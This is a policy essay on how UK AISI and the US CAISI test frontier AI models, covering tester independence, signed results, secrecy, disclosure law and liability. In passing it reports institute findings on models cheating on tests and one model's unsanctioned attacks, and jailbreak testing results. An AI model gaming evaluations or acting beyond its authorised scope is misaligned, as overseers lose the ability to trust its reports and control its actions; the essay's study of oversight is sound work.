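The 737 MAX's certificate was authentic throughout, but the FAA had relied on Boeing's description of a system that Boeing then changed. This was the snapshot problem in a case where lives were at stake. UK AISI and CAISI are more independent in one respect, because they run their own tests, but they too depend on the developer to supply the right version and report later changes. An institute that gave approvals would need developers to have a legal duty to report such changes, and the 737 MAX shows that it could not count on them to comply.

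### How well the comparison holds for AI

The institutes could build on existing rules. CAISI is part of NIST, which already has rules for identifying what it tested, stating uncertainty, correcting mistakes and keeping its name out of advertisements. None of these rules requires NIST to be certain how the tested object will perform later, so they would also suit a count of successful attacks by one snapshot of a model.

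The fact that software changes is not a decisive objection either. Eleven of the cryptographic module programme's twelve types of submission are for less than a full new validation. They cover changes such as an updated algorithm, a new brand name or a repaired security flaw. A developer that altered only a model's refusals could similarly ask for a partial retest. But a cryptographic module has separate parts with known functions, so its engineers can usually say what a change will affect. Retraining a model to refuse more questions about chemistry may also change how well it writes code, and the developer may not know until somebody tests it.

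The argument against the comparison is stronger for the tests themselves. NIST can calibrate a thermometer because scientists agree on what a degree is. It requires an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, before anyone may claim that a measurement traces back to its standards. Hacking ability has no agreed unit to which a test result could be traced. UK AISI's test on a simulated company network measures only success on that network. According to its definitions, NIST follows an international standard, ISO 33401, for what a reference-material certificate must contain. No equally settled standard exists for reporting a model's score, and NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a report partly by CAISI, cautions that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance or misjudge the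 uncertainty.

This is a good reason to avoid certificates, which need an agreed requirement, but a weaker reason to avoid signed measurements. NIST's second protein value also depends on the method used, and NIST said so when it published the value. The institutes could state the same condition when they publish their results.

Secrecy also limits the comparison with other fields. Any accredited laboratory can obtain the FIPS 140 standard and test against it. NIST keeps its face recognition images secret, but it has run hundreds of algorithms on them, so a reader can at least compare one product with the rest. A single score from a secret hacking test allows neither check. The institutes could let readers compare models by testing a few older, openly available ones alongside the new one and signing all the scores together. Outsiders could then judge whether the test ranked the familiar models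 sensibly before relying on it for the new one.

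## Who controls the testers

When the National Bureau of Standards found that a battery additive did nothing, its director came under pressure from both the seller and the Commerce Secretary. UK AISI and the US centre face the same two pressures. A third problem arises when the people who run a test also decide what counts as passing. A testing institute can easily be independent of the developers it tests, the ministers above it, or whoever sets the standard without being independent of the other two. For example, an institute that takes no money from AI companies may still have a director whom a minister can dismiss at short notice.

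### Independence from developers

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs the developers' money. But both rely on developers to hand over unreleased models voluntarily, which gives the institutes a reason to avoid offending them.

Outsiders cannot tell how far the agreements restrict the testers, because the terms are largely unpublished. A developer might have the right to read a report in advance, to ask for changes, or to veto it. The US centre, CAISI, may have become less open about its terms. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, citing reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements and asking why. A signed result could include a line on whether the developer had reviewed the text and what changes it had requested.

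Staff also move between the companies and the institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI. Someone who hopes to join a company next year, or who still owns shares in it, has a reason to judge its model leniently. But few people outside the companies know how to bring out a frontier model's full capabilities, and an institute that refused to hire from them would depend even more on the developers' own explanations. Having the people who sign a result declare their recent employers and their shares would be more practical.

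UK AISI does joint research with some of the companies it tests, including Google DeepMind. This research gives the institute knowledge it could not get from a few weeks of testing. But a team may be writing a paper with a company in the same month that it has to decide whether to publish unfavorable findings about the company's model.

The best evidence that developers do not control UK AISI is what it has published about them, though some of this is weaker than it looks. A finding that a model is very good at hacking is alarming, but it also shows customers that the model is powerful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. This reflects well on UK AISI's skill, but a company loses little by admitting to a vulnerability it has already fixed. The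 institute's reports on cheating and on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks are more convincing, because no company would want them as advertising. They show that developers cannot block everything, but nobody outside knows what else the institute found.

No comparable evidence exists for the American centre, which has published assessments only of Chinese models since becoming CAISI. Republican Senator Budd praised the centre's experts as a trusted resource for "America's top AI innovators" in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). A company can trust a tester because it is competent and keeps secrets, or because it never causes trouble, and the public record does not show which applies here.

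### Independence from ministers

CAISI had three leaders in four months of 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Axios reported that officials pushed him out after four days. Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

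Fall held the job for three months. The department confirmed on 20 July that he was resigning, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The accounts disagree about why Burns and Fall left, but in all of them the administration could replace the person in charge of testing within days, without having to show that he had done anything wrong. In the battery-additive affair, Allen Astin at least had test records that an outside academy could check, whereas Burns had no time to produce any.

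Ministers can also influence what the centre looks for. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Khanna complained in August that, according to news reports, CAISI had stopped publishing such findings in its latest evaluations. There may be an innocent reason, such as a decision that hacking was more urgent. Readers of the recent reports cannot tell whether CAISI dropped the tests or ran them and withheld the results.

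Politicians have also used the published findings. When CAISI released its comparison of DeepSeek with American models in 2025, Lutnick said that American AI dominated. He had some basis for this, since CAISI's figures showed DeepSeek well behind. But 19 benchmarks do not measure dominance, and CAISI had published no report that season on the weaknesses of an American model. Lutnick was also hardly neutral about the results. When he renamed the institute a few months earlier, he promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", according to CIO Dive.

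Such findings also have defenders in Congress. Budd wrote his letter in June 2026, after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). He praised the centre for comparing Chinese and American models "in a public fashion" and argued that open findings help future researchers. This support is useful, but it is strongest for reports that make American companies look good.

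That same month, the administration took its most forceful action against a developer, imposing export controls by letter, which led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, had been the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also makes competing models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had openly expressed disdain for the company.

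The concerns may have been well founded, but the episode shows that a company worried about a model may take the matter to a Cabinet member who has no testers of his own. If CAISI had already signed a result on the two models, outsiders could have compared the government's action with its evidence. Even if the evidence had been classified, a commitment dated before the letter would have shown later that nobody wrote the report to justify the decision.

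UK AISI has no stronger legal protection. The government created it inside a ministerial department and later renamed it, both by administrative decision, and it still appears to have no basis in statute. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation to make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government then repeatedly delayed the AI bill that was expected to do this.

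The institute has influence but no legal powers. It feeds into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer, and Leung, one of its leaders, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer also lists a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, among the institute's government links. A worrying test result can therefore reach the prime minister quickly. But Leung's two roles also make it harder to show that the institute is independent, because the government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Ministers have so far let UK AISI publish results that annoyed those companies, but a new minister could stop this.

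### Who sets the pass mark

UK AISI and CAISI design most of the tests they run. This matters less than it might, because neither institute decides what score is acceptable. Developers have largely decided that in their own safety policies. In September 2026, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards instead and to require independent audits.

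The US government already has its own threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its hacking abilities pass a classified level. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners", a selected group that includes operators of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets this threshold and decides which models have passed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

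Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% and a new model scores 62%. If the official who wrote the threshold would prefer not to delay the model, he can decide that 65% was the right level all along. He need not be dishonest, since anyone who sees the score first can easily think of reasons why the test was a bit too strict. Because the threshold is classified, nobody would notice the change. The NSA could prevent this by publishing a commitment to the threshold and the test before it receives the model. Inspectors with security clearance could later check that neither had changed.

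Other agencies should in principle provide some check on the NSA. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the NSA shares responsibility for setting up the classified tests with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, so CISA is unlikely to win an argument with the NSA about how to measure hacking ability.

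The Federation instead proposes that the Defense Department name federally funded research and development centres as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These outside organisations do long-term research for the government under agreements that restrict work for anyone else. They take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government authorises cloud services. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts.

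This would solve the problem of developers' money, but it would do less about the NSA. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the Federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Its scientists could probably catch a technical error, but they would find it harder to say publicly that their sponsor had moved a threshold for political reasons. A centre sponsored mainly by another department would be a better choice.

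The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. No public criteria exist now, so a hospital group seeking early access to a model to find security flaws in its own network could not tell whether it qualified or, if officials turned it down, why.

### Whether a signature would make the testers more independent

A signature helps most against distortion. If CAISI had signed its DeepSeek results and included a sentence on what the 19 benchmarks did and did not cover, Lutnick could still have announced that American AI dominated, but any journalist could have checked his announcement against an authentic text. An official who wanted to change the findings would have to get the signatories to sign something false, or replace them, and either would probably leave witnesses.

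Omissions would also be easier to see, provided that the institute signed something before it had the results. Suppose CAISI signed a plan to test a Chinese model on hacking, chemistry and censorship. If the final report covered only the first two, Khanna could see from the plan that the censorship test was missing, without relying on news reports, and ask about it.

Much depends on who controls the private key. If the director holds it, a minister who replaces the director also gets control of the key, and CAISI's key would have changed hands repeatedly in 2026. Cryptography allows an institute to split the key among, for example, five senior scientists, so that at least three have to cooperate to sign a statement. A minister who wanted a false statement would then have to persuade or replace several people. Joint statements with a foreign institute, such as the Kimi K3 assessment, offer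 more protection because no single government appoints both signatories. Both arrangements also make it easier to block a true statement, since three of the five scientists or either of the two governments could refuse to sign.

The simplest way for a minister to control a tester is to stop it from publishing, and signing does not prevent this. An administration that can pause public reports can also pause signed ones. At most, if the signed notices were numbered, a break in the series would be obvious, whereas the 2026 pause was revealed only by leaks to newspapers.

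Signing might also make things worse. An official seal is useful to politicians. A commerce secretary with a signed federal document ranking an American model first would cite it in trade negotiations, and would have more reason to care who wrote the tests. Much of the pressure would then fall on earlier decisions about which models to test, which benchmarks to use and whom to appoint, and a signature on the final text would reveal little about those. Named signatories would also be easier to attack. Burns may have lost his job because of where he used to work, before he had signed anything. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some private evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety.

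Developers would also react to signing. A company that tolerates a critical blog post may fight over the exact wording of a permanent signed statement, and it can threaten to withhold its next model. The institute might end up with blander findings or fewer models to test. This is a serious drawback under a voluntary system, especially for results that embarrass the developer, which the public most needs. It would matter much less if the law required developers to cooperate.

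On balance, signing test results does more to protect the findings than the people who made them. A signature would have made it easier to correct Lutnick's description of the DeepSeek report, but it would not have kept Burns or Fall in office.

### What three American bills would change

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, none of them law, that would make testing compulsory in some form. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing, and therefore in what the government would have to sign.

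| Proposal | Who tests | What the government decides | What the government could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Test results and decisions |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release | Approvals |
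| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Licences for the verifiers; orders to block |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make evaluators independent of developers. They would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the company could not refuse. Evaluators who worked inside a company for years might come to see problems the way its employees do, so they would need to rotate. They would still be much more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the government's behalf.

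This proposal would do the least to make testing independent of ministers. The government would write the standard, test the model and decide whether to release it, and the Commerce Secretary, whose department replaced Burns, would make the final decision. The centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research. These powers may well be necessary, but they would give a politician more reason to want a favourable test result.

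The bill's timetable makes this worse. The Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, the full system for testing whether a model was dangerous would not exist until about July 2028. Signed results from the existing voluntary tests would be especially valuable in that period because they would be the only fixed evidence anyone could use to judge an order.

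The bill may still change. Beyer said in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text. The sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency from the companies and civil penalties. These concern what developers must disclose. An institute would need a separate rule to publish its own findings over a Secretary's objection. The rule could, for instance, require it to issue each result within 60 days unless a named official signs a reason for the delay.

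Under the MONITOR Act, a verification organisation would measure the model, and the government would then decide whether to approve it. If each signed its own part, outsiders could see whether a refusal followed from the measurements. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as, in effect, formalising what the Trump administration already does. A licensing law would at least make the government take responsibility for each decision. At present, it can stop a model by letter without saying which official was responsible.

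The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Trahan's office, the draft would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A legal basis would have made the centre harder to abolish, but it would not have made the director harder to dismiss, which was the actual problem in 2026.

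In July, Obernolte put forward a shorter bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, which proposed federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) explains that an under secretary would license and oversee the verification organisations. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time they deployed it. They could black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, noted that the Commerce Department could also suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. Obernolte's version would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits. Trahan's revision would not override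 stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Under the July rules, the hospital would still read the developer's account, after the developer had chosen what to black out. Attaching a summary written and signed by the verifier to the developer's report would address this with little extra work. The under secretary could make this summary a condition of the verifier's licence.

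### Private auditors and who chooses them

Two of the three bills rely on private testers. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads the force. A company that hires its own auditor can decline to rehire it. Banks had the same power over credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid for the ratings on their own mortgage bonds and could shop around for a generous one.

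*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes to break that link. Congress would create a clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards. Participating AI companies would pay fees to support the auditors, but the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each model, so auditors would not risk losing a client by reporting something unwelcome. The United States has a partial precedent in the auditing of company accounts, where a board under government oversight supervises the auditors but companies still choose their own.

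The scheme's weak point is its voluntary fees, which let a developer that expects a bad audit stay out and hire a friendlier firm. It would therefore work best if the law or large buyers required a clearinghouse audit. The federal government, itself a large buyer, could start by requiring one in its own contracts.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that a federal agency can stay independent. They expect two Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If Garcia and Siegel Singh are right, Congress could not fully protect a director of the US centre. But the clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight, so an administration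 could try to influence the results through accreditation.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports the opposing view, arguing that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Great American AI Act would have provided $100 million a year, or $20 million per developer, although the centre would also have had to pay for its work on standards and licensing. The Institute warns that the government can enforce a testing requirement only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

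As a compromise, the clearinghouse could assign routine tests to private auditors, while the government centre repeated a random sample of them and ran the classified tests. If both signed their results, repeated differences between their scores would expose a lenient auditor or a politically managed government centre.

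## What is kept secret and on what grounds

A government centre can expose a lenient private auditor only if it publishes its own scores. The three main reasons to keep such scores secret are that a report could help someone misuse the model, reveal a developer's trade secrets, or let developers train on the test. Each reason justifies hiding some parts of a report, but not all of it.

### Misuse, trade secrets and spoiled tests

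A transcript of a successful attack, a jailbreak that still works, or a description of an unfixed software flaw can serve as instructions for another attack. A score is much less useful to an attacker, although it may show which model to choose. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI disclosed that the model never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known flaw. CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported how often the best one worked, without printing the prompt.

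Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems may attract attackers.

Developers worry more about competitors. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, called confidentiality terms "critical" for those who want to keep their models from spreading, including through public disclosure requests. This is a strong argument for protecting a model's weights and design, but a much weaker one for protecting test scores, because no competitor can rebuild a model from its score. Before launch, a score could still reveal that a model exists and roughly how good it is, but after launch the developer usually advertises both.

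CAISI's GLM-5.2 results show why testers hide their questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate programs into other languages, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap grew from about 6 points to 36, which could mean that GLM-5.2's developer trained it on problems like the public ones. But Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 26 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, so PortBench may be harder or measure a different skill. CAISI published the PortBench scores and a short description of the test, but not the questions.

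### Executive Order 14409

Much of the current American secrecy dates from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified testing process and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director has a say in setting the threshold and, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model meets it.

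The order lets the agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not provide for telling the public. The words "such a determination" come directly after this passage, so they could also mean that the NSA director decides when to share, which is how Senator Ted Budd read them. On either reading, the passage concerns the classified process and does not prohibit CAISI from publishing its unclassified tests.

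The order makes the government's early access to a model subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It does not specify whether these terms also cover test results. A developer could ask for them to cover results when it negotiates with the government, and the public would probably not find out.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government can therefore use this section to decide that a model is covered, but not to require approval before release. It still has other powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models on 12 June. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The department lifted the controls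 on 30 June.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The Journal linked the pause to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

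In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which would still allow classified findings to be withheld. His main examples of useful publications were CAISI's reports on the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models.

CAISI announced its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and published the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI six days later. Either the pause never covered Chinese models or officials relaxed it for them within six weeks. The second seems slightly more likely, because the Journal's story, as relayed, contains no exception for foreign models and Budd evidently feared losing those reports. No official has publicly explained what happened.

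The Kimi K3 assessment also gave less information about American models. The earlier GLM-5.2 report named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gave their scores, but the text of the new assessment referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". UK AISI and CAISI did not explain the change, so it is unclear whether it was related to the pause.

Officials were pleased with the Kimi K3 results. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them, and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, used them to argue that the panic over Kimi should stop. Yet UK AISI and CAISI had announced that a model anyone could soon download was capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. If fear of misuse were the main reason for withholding results, officials should have been especially worried about publishing these.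 Confidentiality better explains why these results were published while others were withheld, because CAISI had no agreement with Moonshot to protect, though politics may also have played a part.

No public statement has lifted the pause. The centre, renamed CAISSI, has continued to publish work on how to test models. It worked with Scale on the DualChem benchmark released in October, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was too broad when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, CAISSI also asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people with a task, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But by December the record contained no new CAISSI assessment of any particular model, Chinese or American, after Kimi K3.

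### The August framework and the lawsuit

The order also told agencies to design the voluntary framework under which developers would submit models. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished, but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that several large technology companies had travelled to Washington to review the current draft.

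Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing, according to the Daily Signal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right to separate the two, because developers could cheat if they saw the test questions early, but not just by knowing how long testing lasts and who grades it. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework's release in September, Semafor reported.

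Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the text, participants, terms and legal basis, but expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds. NIST is not a defendant. Even a complete victory would therefore give the public the programme's rules but no test results.

The first records arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows some of the 132 pages from the White House science office, almost all of them greyed out. Marcus learned little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records, and the two sides reached an agreement that month.

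On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 relevant records, with 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. With its answer came an index describing each record, which courts require so that a requester can challenge the reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a small news site, summarises the index:

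| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | Classified information; another secrecy law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | Classified information; another secrecy law; commercial information |

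The government now claimed that the document was exempt because it was classified, although its own official had called it unclassified. As far as the public record shows, the court had not ruled on the claim by early December.

### What disclosure law protects

Under FOIA, a federal agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The August remark is awkward for the government but may not settle the case. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a record after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part and the agency considers each document individually. The court may therefore want to know when officials classified the framework and who made the decision.

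The exemption for internal deliberations generally protects drafts and advice, but not the final rules an agency applies. It therefore matters whether the framework was finished, as the official told Axios, or was still changing, as its defenders said. The government also invokes a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents.

For test results, the exemption for commercial information matters most. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. Courts have generally held that this excludes information the government creates itself, unless releasing it would reveal something the company supplied. The weights of an unreleased model would qualify. A score that CAISI measured on its own test would be much harder to withhold on this ground, though a detailed report might contain facts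 about the model's design.

The wording of the testing agreements could affect what the government can keep secret. A federal law on cooperative research lets a government laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years under a certain kind of agreement with a company, even if the laboratory produced the results itself. A spokesperson described the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, which suggests that they are a different kind, but outsiders cannot check without seeing them.

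Government testers also have a personal reason for caution, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. A scientist who is unsure whether a sentence reveals a trade secret will probably leave it out. The institute could remove most of this risk by having the developer consent, in the testing agreement, to the publication of specified facts. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

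In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI through its parent department. The Act's exemptions for national security and commercial interests both require officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest. A minister can certify that the national security exemption applies, and a tribunal can review the certificate. Information that GCHQ supplied, or that relates to GCHQ, is exempt without this weighing. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so UK AISI could more easily withhold a report written with the centre than one it wrote alone. A separate exemption covers information that a company supplied in confidence, but that exemption would not obviously cover UK AISI's own measurements. No request to UK AISI has become a test case comparable to Protect Democracy's.

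FOIA requests are also too slow for this purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026) reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. At that pace, someone who asked about Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day its system card was published, would have had an answer on 25 September, but Mythos 5 was already out by June.

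### What an institute could sign in public

The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026) asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary". Test results could be handled the same way, with the institute signing a short public statement and keeping the rest in an annex. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the annex. The table suggests which results to *put* in each.

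| Information | Main reason for secrecy | When the institute could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | May reveal an unannounced model | At release |
| Which dangers the institute tested | Little | At release |
| A coarse result band | May show attackers which model to choose | At release or after a fixed delay |
| Exact scores | As above, with more detail | Usually with the band |
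| Working jailbreaks and unfixed flaws | Misuse | After a fix, if at all |
| Test questions | Developers could train on them | When the institute retires the test |
| Weights and design | Trade secrets | Only if the developer agrees |

A signed statement that a test took place would often disclose nothing new. For example, OpenAI named both institutes in its system card for GPT-5.5. The institute could describe the test's scope using a standard list of dangers, so that no unusual entry would hint at secret intelligence.

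A result band needs more thought, because luck can often decide which band the public sees. Suppose the institute sorted models by their successes in ten attempts on the simulated company network, with bands of 0, 1 to 3, and 4 or more. A model with a true success rate of 30% would land in the middle band only about 62% of the time, in the top band 35% of the time, and in the bottom band 3% of the time.

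A comparison with public models, using the average number of steps completed, would be steadier. UK AISI and CAISI have published something similar, placing Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. A public statement could read "above the best open-weight model tested, below the leading closed models" and omit the numbers. The hospital could then judge roughly how worried to be, while an attacker would learn little about how to carry out an attack. But a band of "above every public model" could make an unreleased model a more attractive target for theft, so the institute should wait until release to publish it.

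### When silence gives the answer away

Selective publication can reveal what the institute meant to withhold. If CAISSI signed reassuring bands for nine new models and nothing for the tenth, readers would assume the tenth was dangerous, and they would often be right.

Suppose one model in ten is alarming, and the institute withholds the band for every alarming model and, because of delays and paperwork, for 5% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would withhold the band for 100 alarming ones and 45 harmless ones. A reader who noticed a missing band could conclude the model had a 69% chance of being alarming (100 out of 145), up from 10%.

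The institute could disguise the alarming results by withholding more harmless ones, as intelligence agencies do when they refuse to confirm or deny something even if they have nothing to hide. But if it withheld half of the harmless results at random, a withheld result would still have an 18% chance of being alarming (100 out of 550), and the public would lose 450 reassuring results. Withholding everything would return that chance to 10%. CAISSI's silence about American models has the one advantage of not singling out alarming results, but UK AISI removes much of that advantage by publishing findings on some of the same models.

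It would be better if the timing did not depend on the result. The institute could publish every band, including the worst, 30 days after a model's release, so that the wait would reveal nothing about the result. Developers would have a month to fix problems, and the institute would not have to decide case by case whether a finding was too alarming to publish. But a hospital that bought the model in its first month would have only the developer's account. The institute could shorten the delay, provided it did so for every model.

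The government would still sometimes need an exception, for instance if a model had found a flaw in widely used software that would take six months to fix. Readers would notice the exception, but they might have guessed anyway that officials were worried about the model. Outsiders can infer this when a developer restricts a new model to government-vetted partners, as OpenAI reportedly agreed to do in late June.

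A missing notice would be more ambiguous than a missing band, because the developer might have refused to take part or the institute might not have had time to test the model. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that staying out could harm a developer's reputation enough to make the voluntary system nearly compulsory in practice. Notices would add to that pressure, which is useful when a large developer is avoiding a test but unfair to a small company that the institute never invited. The institute could prevent this by publishing its rule for choosing models and the names of the companies it had invited.

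## Who would be liable for a signed result

If an institute publishes results routinely, some will mislead people who act on them. Suppose an institute signs a statement that a snapshot of a new model failed in all ten attempts to complete the simulated company network. The statement reassures the hospital from the opening example, which lets the released model work inside its own network without extra monitoring. Criminals hijack the model and use it to shut down the hospital's computers. Repairs cost $2 million, and a patient is seriously injured because her doctors cannot see her records.

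No court appears to have ruled on a liability claim over a government test of an AI model. The closest cases are lawsuits over official checks on aircraft, vaccines, houses and boats. Some plaintiffs won, and the differences between the cases show where an AI institute would be at risk.

### Suing the US government

People can sue the US government for damages only where Congress has agreed to it. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress accepted liability for federal employees' carelessness where a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the employee acted. NIST has its headquarters in Maryland, so Maryland law would probably apply to much of the US centre's work. Claimants must first file a claim with the agency, within two years, and a judge decides any claim that reaches court without a jury. They generally cannot sue the employee, so a scientist who signed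 a result as part of her job would not have to pay damages herself.

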